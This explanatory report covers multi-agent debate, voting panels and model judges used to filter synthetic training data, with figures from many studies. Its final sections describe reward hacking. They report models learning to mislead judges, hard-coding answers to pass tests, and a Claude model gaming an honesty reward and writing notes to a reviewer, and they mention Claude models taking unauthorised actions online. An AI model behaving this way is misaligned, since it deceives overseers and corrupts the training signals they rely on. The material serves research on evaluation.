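When several judges vote on one of Beam's tasks, they don't see each other's reasons. In *multi-agent debate*, models read each other's arguments and can change their answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) set out the usual form. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own, which can be repeated for several rounds. According to the conference version of the paper, the copies start with a range of answers and almost always converge on a single, more accurate one. They also tend to drop facts they disagree about.

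*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate among models to filter training data for *guardrails*, which are classifiers that check whether a chatbot's output breaks a policy. A general guardrail recognises common harms, but it may not handle a company's own rules, such as one against revealing where its employees are. Companies rarely have enough labelled examples to train their own guardrail, so BARRED has a model write them.

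### How BARRED makes an example

BARRED starts with a policy and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini, which does every job in the pipeline, lists the ways cases can vary and the possible values of each. The pipeline picks one of these values and a label at random. The model then writes a borderline case that should have that label, and gives its reasoning.

An *advocate* defends the proposed label and never changes its position. Two judges first assess the case on their own. One has instructions to favour recall, so it flags anything that might meet the criterion, while the other is strict. If either disagrees with the label, the judges read all the arguments and decide again. There are at most two rounds.

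A case with the proposed label $y$ passes if, in some round $t$ up to the limit $T$,

$$v_{1,t} + v_{2,t} + \dots + v_{k,t} = k.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges, and $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if judge $i$ chooses label $y$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. So all the judges must agree with the proposed label in the same round.

In an invented example, a furniture shop's chatbot must never promise a delivery date. The pipeline prompts the model for a borderline case labeled "no promise", and the model writes the reply "Your sofa should be with you by the 14th."

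| Round | Recall-minded judge | Strict judge | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise, because the reply names a date (0) | No promise, because "should" makes it an estimate (1) | 1 | Not accepted |
| 2 | No promise, because an estimate isn't a commitment (1) | No promise (1) | 2 | Accepted |

If the recall-minded judge had continued to object, the generator would have received its objection and rewritten the case for a new debate. The pipeline drops a case after a set number of failed rewrites.

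The reply is borderline because "promise" is vague, and the shop's manager might well agree with the first judge. The debate determines how the guardrail will apply the policy, even though the judges can't find out what the policy's author intended.

### What the second round can change

A case that both judges accept in the first round passes immediately, so the second round can't catch a mistake that both judges made in the first. It can only give rejected cases another chance. Compared with a single unanimous vote by the same judges, adding the second round can raise both the share of right cases that pass ($a$ in the purity formula) and the share of wrong cases that pass ($b$).

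Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. In the first round, they accept 64 of 100 correctly labelled cases and 4 of 100 mislabelled ones. If, after discussion, they also accept half of the remaining correct cases and 5% of the remaining mislabelled ones, the totals rise to 82 and about 9. The training set is larger, but the share of correct labels falls from 94% to 90%.

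In one of Mazza and Levi's real cases, a text labelled "no health advice" explained what an adjuvant does in a flu vaccine. The judge that favoured recall first classified it as advice, then changed its verdict after the others argued that the text didn't tell anyone what to do. The second round probably saved a good example. In another case, a research plan labelled as valid relied on a tool that the task didn't provide. One judge flagged this and the other changed its verdict, but a single vote requiring unanimity would also have rejected the plan.

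BARRED sets out to find borderline cases, but its filter favours clear ones, so rewriting a case to pass the filter can make it less useful. One case was meant to test whether a list of symptoms counts as health advice. The judges still disagreed after two rounds, so the generator wrote a new version without the symptoms. The new version is easier to agree on, but it no longer tests that question.

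The pipeline ran 1,350 debates for the research-plan task, and in more than 30% of them the judges did not accept the label at once. If these debates produced all 1,000 training examples for the task, at least 55 examples passed only because a judge changed its verdict.

### Results with and without debate

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and trained small models on them. The tasks were to detect whether a user had repeated a message too often, whether a chatbot had revealed an employee's GPS location, whether a research plan followed its instructions, and whether a text contained health advice. The table shows accuracy on the human-curated tests, each with 112 to 200 examples.

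| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on BARRED data | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on BARRED data | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| OSS-Safeguard-20B, a general guardrail | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

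The trained GPT-4.1-nano was about as accurate as GPT-5-mini on three tasks, with differences of three test cases or fewer. On health advice, it was 16 points better, which is surprising because GPT-5-mini had written and checked all its training data. A company would gain a guardrail that is cheaper and faster to run, even where accuracy is the same.

In the ablation, accuracy on human-curated examples was 85% with debate, 58% with no verification, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgment.

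The ablation shows that some outside check was essential, but not that the check had to be a debate. The version without verification had no judges, objections or rewrites. A fairer comparison would have the same two judges vote once and send any objections to the generator. Mazza and Levi didn't test this, so evidence on what discussion adds to a vote has to come from other experiments.

### The arithmetic of panels

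Voting alone can improve a filter a great deal if the judges err independently. With three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896.$$

If all three must accept an item, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of wrong items pass, but so do only $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of right ones. The panel therefore rejects 48.8% of the good items. The purity formula shows when this is worthwhile:

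| Rule | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Purity if 20% were right | Purity if 2% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 68% | 15% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 94% | 57% |

A developer who can generate more candidates cheaply will often prefer the unanimous rule, despite the waste.

These figures change if the judges make the same mistakes. Let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The panel then carries about as much information as this number of independent votes:

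$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges with $r = 0.5$ count as $9/5 = 1.8$ votes. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

Shared errors do the most harm to the unanimous rule. Suppose each of three judges still accepts 20% of wrong items, but half of these mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then about 0.44. The panel accepts about 10% of wrong items, instead of the 0.8% it would accept if the errors were independent, because all three judges accept every item in the blind spot.

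### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same option.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
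|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so part of the agreement may come from well-designed distractors. But pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but increase the proportion that the judges share. When Kim and colleagues used single models as answer keys, these models also overrated weaker ones, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

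*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%.

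Choosing judges from different families, as Reflection did for Beam's office tasks, helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the highest, 0.603, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.456.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still useful for filtering, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the judges disagreed. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

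BARRED's judges are two copies of one model, GPT-5-mini, which probably makes their errors more alike. Giving them opposite instructions may help, because a "violation" label must pass the strict judge and a "no violation" label must pass the one that flags doubtful cases. But the instructions can't correct a factual error or a misreading of the policy that both copies share.

### Choosing topics and checking answers

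*LiteLong* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used debate to choose topics for long training documents. For each of about 4,500 subject categories from the book trade, two models proposed topics and criticised each other's proposals. A much smaller model then rejected weak or overlapping topics. The pipeline retrieved existing documents on each remaining topic and joined them into samples of 128,000 tokens.

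A model trained on these samples averaged 61.90 on two tests of long-document skills. When one model proposed the topics without debate or filtering, the average was 61.45. The two setups differ in the number of models as well as in the use of debate, and a gap of 0.45 points could easily be noise. Using the book trade's categories instead of ones that GPT-4o had invented made a difference of almost two points.

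The small judge seemed better at spotting bad topics than at choosing good ones. When the pipeline kept only the topics the judge approved, the score fell to 61.34, slightly below the score without debate. Using the judge only to reject topics therefore made sense.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *R1-SyntheticVL*, had four models try to solve each synthetic question about images without discussing it. The pipeline kept a question if at least one model's answer matched the stored answer. It also used questions on which the models disagreed as a guide to writing harder ones.

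BARRED requires every judge to agree, whereas this filter requires only one. That keeps hard questions, which most of the models may fail, but it also lets in more wrong answers, particularly because the same four models helped write the questions and a model could approve its own mistake. The check still seems to have been useful, since adding it raised the trained model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 73.0 to 74.6.

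### Debate against plain voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In one condition, the most common first answer won. In the others, the copies debated for two, three or five rounds before the vote. In some debates the copies saw all of each other's answers, in some they saw only a few, and in some a central agent combined the answers.

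| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

More rounds of debate usually made the results worse. For Qwen, voting's whole advantage came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting was about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

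Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model that works like an urn. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The share of right balls rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is

$$0.6\left(\tfrac{7}{11}\right) + 0.4\left(\tfrac{6}{11}\right) = 0.6.$$

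The expected share doesn't change, so the process is a *martingale*. In the model, an agent's belief in each answer grows with the number of other agents that give it. If the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees matches its own, debate can make the group more confident and uniform, but it doesn't make the group more accurate on average.

The urn cannot represent a good argument, because every answer counts equally whatever the reasons behind it. When Choi and colleagues locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, debate reached about 83% with Qwen. This method requires knowing the answers already, so it can't be used in practice. Encouraging agents to keep or adopt the majority answer raised the score only to about 76%, slightly below a plain vote.

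### When arguments add information

Several later papers look for conditions under which the martingale result doesn't hold. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat voting under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that more varied first answers raise the chance of success before debate begins, and that debate itself helps if agents weigh each other's answers by confidence and that confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models trained to criticise arguments well.

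Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain over voting into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = HR + MI - VL.$$

$H$ is the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and $R$ is the share of those that debate recovers. $M$ is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and $I$ is the share of those on which debate finds it. $V$ is the share that voting gets right, and $L$ is the share of those that debate changes to a wrong answer.

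Suppose voting gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a minority of voters has the right answer on 20 of the other 30. If debate corrects 30% of those 20, finds the answer to one of the remaining ten and turns 5% of the 70 right answers wrong, the net gain is $6 + 1 - 3.5 = 3.5$ questions. If it turns 10% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is zero. Debate helps most when a minority is often right against the majority and a correct majority is rarely persuaded to change its answer.

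Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to reasons by removing the stated answers from arguments in real debates where the agents disagreed. Correct reasoning still moved two small models further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length did. The models were therefore doing more than counting how often an answer appeared.

Discussion also helped in complete debates. A judge that chose the final answer from the agents' first replies raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but after three rounds of discussion accuracy reached 78.5%. However, discussion can also lead agents to abandon right answers. In one experiment with four agents, at least one began with the right answer on 84.0% of questions. After five rounds, that was true of only 76.3%, which was also the group's accuracy. This was still four points higher than the 72.3% that voting on the first answers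 would have scored. On one maths benchmark, debate lowered the accuracy of all four groups of agents that used one particular model, even though each group had questions on which a minority of agents began with the right answer and could have persuaded the rest.

Giving the models evidence to examine may matter more than giving them opposing roles. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model defended a factual claim, another attacked it and a third decided. All three had the same sources. The table compares the accuracy of this debate with that of other methods on 500 claims. GPT-4o was the deciding model in the debate and the model used in the other methods.

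| Method | Sources chosen by human fact-checkers | No sources |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 34.4% |
| Majority of three | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| Two models cooperating | 75.2% | 40.6% |
| Debate | 75.8% | 41.6% |

Debate beat the vote when the models had good sources, but cooperation did almost as well. On one claim about a New Zealand law, the single model and the majority relied on reports of a rejected amendment, while a debater pointed to a clause in the law itself, which gave the deciding model something new to check. Debate did worse than the vote without sources, except when Llama 3.1 made the decision, perhaps because the debaters were a different model from the Llama voters.

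Llama also wrongly labeled the evidence as conflicting on 26.2% of the claims where it could make that mistake, compared with 12.6% for a single model without debate. Training on debates with human verdicts cut this error rate to 1.5% and raised Llama's accuracy with automatically retrieved sources from 53.4% to 72.0%. But a model trained on human verdicts without debates scored 70.2%, so most of the improvement probably came from the verdicts.

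In BARRED, the judge who noticed the missing tool added information, because the other judge could check the claim against the list of tools. But when the judges debated what counts as health advice, they had no further evidence about where the policy's author would draw the line, so more argument could make them agree without making the label more likely to be right. In such cases, asking the author would be more useful than a third round of debate.

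## How well model judges match human judgement

People who use model judges to filter writing and conversation assume that the judges decide much as a person would. Two experiments from November 2026 give some idea of how true this is. One trained models on a judge's preferences, and the other compared automatic graders' judgements with those of investment bankers, one criterion at a time.

### Human and synthetic data at the same price

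Developers often train chat models on *preference pairs*, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labelled. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should get these pairs from people or from models.

A small model based on Llama 3.1 wrote the synthetic pairs. For helpfulness, it took on a random persona, wrote a conversation of one to three turns and answered the last message twice. For summarisation, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries. Qwen3-32B then compared each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the version with more votes became the preferred one. The pipeline dropped the few tied pairs.

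A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, nearly all of it for judging. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human pair costs $1.30, based on what another project had paid its crowdworkers. For $1,000, a developer could get 769 human pairs, about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs or about 51,500 synthetic summarisation pairs.

Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained first to imitate the preferred answers and then with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For each of 2,048 test prompts, another judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answer with a reference answer that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge chose the model's answer.

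Synthetic data did much better than human data at budgets up to $1,000. On helpfulness, the best human data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with its best synthetic set. Quantity probably doesn't explain this gap, because $13,000 of human data contains about as many summary pairs as $200 of synthetic data.

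Spending more on synthetic data soon stopped helping. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars, and one model's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Splitting $13,000 between synthetic and human data generally did worse than spending it all on the better of the two. Human data also varied in quality, and training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores left all three models with lower win rates than they had before training.

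### Who agreed with whom

These win rates are only as good as gpt-oss-20b's verdicts. To check them, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
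| The two people | 80% (κ = 0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and gpt-oss-20b | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and gpt-oss-20b | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. However, with 50 comparisons, each agreement rate involving a person has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. The two models agreed on helpfulness 84% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because one side won most of the comparisons. Their kappa is therefore lower than the two people's.

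Nobody compared the training labels with human judgement, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. People checked the judgements of gpt-oss-20b, which evaluated the trained models, but not those of Qwen3-32B, which labelled the data. The second evaluator, Qwen3.8-27B, is from the same family as the labeller, so it might have similar preferences.

The instructions for judging summaries may also have favoured the synthetic data. Under the instructions given to gpt-oss-20b, a summary that repeated content or was longer than the original post should lose to a shorter, well-formatted one, even if the shorter one covered somewhat less. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. A bias towards short summaries could therefore explain why the synthetic data won, although Banerjee and colleagues are right that a bias towards long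 ones can't. The two people followed the same instructions as the judge, so they may have shared its bias.

### Why 32 votes don't make a label right

Qwen3-32B was very consistent. On average, 91.9% of its votes on a helpfulness pair and 88.1% on a summarisation pair agreed with its majority vote for that pair, so another 32 votes would rarely change the label. The label could still be wrong.

Suppose a judge favours the better answer on 75 of 100 pairs and the worse one on the other 25, and 92% of its votes go to the answer it favours. With one vote per pair, $0.75 \times 0.92 + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 71\%$ of the labels are right. With 32 votes per pair, the majority almost always picks the answer the judge favours, so 75% are right. More votes can't improve on that, because they remove only the random part of the judge's error.

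Shuffling the answers helps expose one systematic error, a preference for whichever answer comes first. A judge that always chose the first answer would split its votes about evenly between the shuffled answers, and the developer could see the problem in its low self-consistency. Shuffling would not expose a judge that always chose the more confidently worded answer, because it would choose the same answer in any order.

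*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. When a judge chose the same answer both times, its choice matched the reference label on 60–69% of pairs. When its choice changed with the order, its first verdict matched on 47–51%, about the rate expected by chance. Dropping inconsistent verdicts would therefore improve a training set, but on pairs like these at least three in ten of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

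### Grading bankers' work one criterion at a time

People may agree more when they judge something specific. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, a test for verifiers with 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a merger model. Each task comes with one agent's attempt and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria. A typical task of this kind would take a banker about five hours, and the result may include a spreadsheet and a presentation.

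Two investment bankers independently decided whether the work met each of the 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.21 and 0.58 in the other experiment. The tasks and people also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. And agreement on each criterion doesn't mean that work meeting them all is good, as the hospital-glove example showed.

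The agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for unmet criteria, which combines *precision*, the share of reported faults that are real, with *recall*, the share of real faults that the verifier reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

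The paper's own verifier, Gandalf, found about 716 of the 831 real faults and reported 111 that weren't real. Its precision was 0.866 and its recall 0.862, for an F1 of 0.864, compared with 0 for a verifier that always answers "met" and so finds no faults.

The table compares four verifiers that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The costs are for grading all 24 tasks once.

| Verifier | How it grades | Wrong verdicts | F1 | Cost |
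|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | An agent chooses which files to open and what to check | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Separate calls read text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Separate calls read the trajectory but not the files | 11.1% | 0.80–0.86 | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | An agent reads files in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |

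AutoRubric's F1 is a range calculated from its error rate. The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago could be chance, but Gandalf costs much less because it grades about half a rubric in one session instead of reopening the files for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 lead over Archipelago was much clearer, at 0.892 against 0.765.

On a private set of 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar, Gandalf scored 0.955 and Archipelago scored 0.842. AutoRubric scored 0.934 at less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost. The trajectory often contains the evidence in these tasks, because it records whether the agent sent a message or booked an appointment.

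### Which design principles helped

Gandalf follows three principles. The verifier should choose how to check each criterion. It should work in the same environment as the agent it grades, with the same tools, but be unable to change the agent's work. It should also get written guidance on the field's conventions, such as which figures accountants show as negative.

The evidence best supports the first principle and giving an agent direct access to the files. RewardKit, a separate verifier that also lets an agent inspect the original files, did about as well as Gandalf with three of four models and cost 24–44% less with all four. But Dücker and colleagues never tested Gandalf with a fixed sequence of steps, so other differences between the systems may explain part of Gandalf's lead.

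Neither the guidance nor the extra data tools clearly improved F1, and all four combinations scored between 0.873 and 0.881. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it found more real faults and reported more false ones. The tools may have been redundant, because the agents had already saved much of the source data with their work, and many criteria stated the expected figure.

Gandalf was wrong on about 5% of criteria about whether a particular figure or section was present, but on about 16% of those about visual style and about 15% of those that required tracing a value between files.

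Two verifiers with similar F1 scores can also make opposite mistakes. The table shows Gandalf with two different models.

| Model | F1 | Unmet criteria it accepts | Met criteria it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 14% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | 3% | 16% |

If the verdicts decided which training examples to keep, GPT-6.1 Sol would produce a much purer set despite its lower F1, because its $a/b$ is far higher. For reinforcement learning, the two would be about equally good, since $a - b$ is almost the same. Dücker and colleagues didn't train a model with any of these verifiers, so they don't know whether a higher F1 leads to better training.

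### Order, length and format

Average agreement can hide a model judge's biases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four model judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the average difference in length between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. The study had no human verdicts, so some of the longer summaries may have been better.

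The effect of order is easier to test, because swapping two summaries can't change which is better. When the judges had to pick a winner between summaries of equal length, they contradicted themselves after a swap on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. Letting them answer "equal" and making them assess each criterion first cut the contradictions by 44–65%.

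Newer judges seem less sensitive to order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Their answer pairs were less closely matched than those of Zarei and colleagues, which may account for part of the difference. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These models are attractive as filters because they cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 judges, but all eight were sensitive to order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

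In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, tested model judges on changes that shouldn't affect a grade. The table shows how often, on average, four older judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the expected grade.

| Change | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | Harmful content, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0% | 61.7% |
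| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% |
| None, graded repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording do. The essay results give little support for this, because the judges did just as badly on unchanged essays. These results mainly suggest that the judges can't reliably place an essay on a six-point scale. On another safety benchmark, paraphrasing did more harm than formatting. Each test used only about ten items, so the harness is more useful to developers for testing their own judges than for ranking biases.

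### Judges that favour their own students

A model that labels or writes training data may later judge the model trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this distorts the judgements. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged comparisons between the students.

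For teachers $A$ and $B$, let $W_{AB}$ be the win rate that judge $B$ gives to $A$'s student, and $\bar{W}_A$ the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

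With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero also results when both judges favour the same student equally, so it doesn't prove that they are fair.

The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relation between the data's writer and the judge | Leakage score |
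|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges mostly couldn't identify their own students' answers, so the favouritism didn't come from recognising them. Style seems to matter more, since the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style.

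The effect was also smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers for DPO. Qwen3-32B had a similar role in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, so any favouritism from the related Qwen evaluator may have been modest, although their models also imitated the answers Qwen3-32B chose. Judges don't always favour their own writing. Zarei and colleagues found no sign that gpt-oss-120b favoured its own summaries more than the other judges did.

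### When a model trains against the judge

In the rubric experiments on medicine and science, a weak judge made more mistakes as a model trained against it. The same can happen with a judge that does well on ordinary answers but usually accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the rare kind and 2% of other wrong answers, and the rare kind makes up 1% of all wrong answers. In a test on ordinary samples, it accepts about 3% of wrong answers. If the rare kind grows to 80% of wrong answers during training, the same judge accepts about 72% of them.

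Wang (2026) measured this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* using school maths problems with known answers. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and their verdicts were the only reward. All the judges in the table are Qwen2.5 models, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model in training | Judge | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers accepted |
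|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

The judges never changed. The largest judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

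When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller model still did not clearly improve, so the judge may not have caused its failure to improve. But accuracy fell steeply only with judges.

The same thing can happen without any training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding phrasing the judge rewarded. Attempts to improve the judge made it fit the ten calibration cases without a matching improvement in its agreement with people on other cases.

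Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed that judges with similar scores on a test of ordinary answers can give different results when used as rewards. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used them as rewards to train other models. One judge graded immediately with the help of a rubric, and its agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Another reasoned before grading and scored 89.3. Models trained with the first judge learned to score highly with it but scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b, while models trained with the second scored highly with both.

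When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind this apparent success for reasoning judges, they found that one 8-billion-parameter model had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what the user asked. It used the same trick in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training but gave the model 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. A second model judge would therefore have confirmed the false improvement. Fresh human ratings of the latest answers, like those Reflection collected for Beam, would probably have shown that the improvement wasn't real.

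## Anthropic's coding environments: what a model learns when cheating passes

A model can learn to satisfy a test suite without doing the task, just as it can learn to mislead a judge. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. The tests check 2000 and 2024, which are leap years, and 1900 and 2023, which aren't. This function passes all four tests:

```python
def is_leap(year):
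    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function gives the wrong answer for 2028, but in reinforcement learning it earns the same reward as a real solution. Programmers call this hard-coding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the tests. A model judge detected the clear cases very well, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

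A model rewarded for cheating may learn something more general than the trick, such as pursuing a high score regardless of the task's purpose, which is a bigger worry than one bad leap-year function. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for this effect using environments from its own training runs.

### Three discarded days and a month's freeze

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests. Much of it is about faults in training environments. Anthropic has found that environments that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

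In February, during reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. It did this even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and Anthropic thinks the habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

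By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed them all before and during training, but a person had to judge each warning. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each had to be fixed and pass a new review before returning to training.

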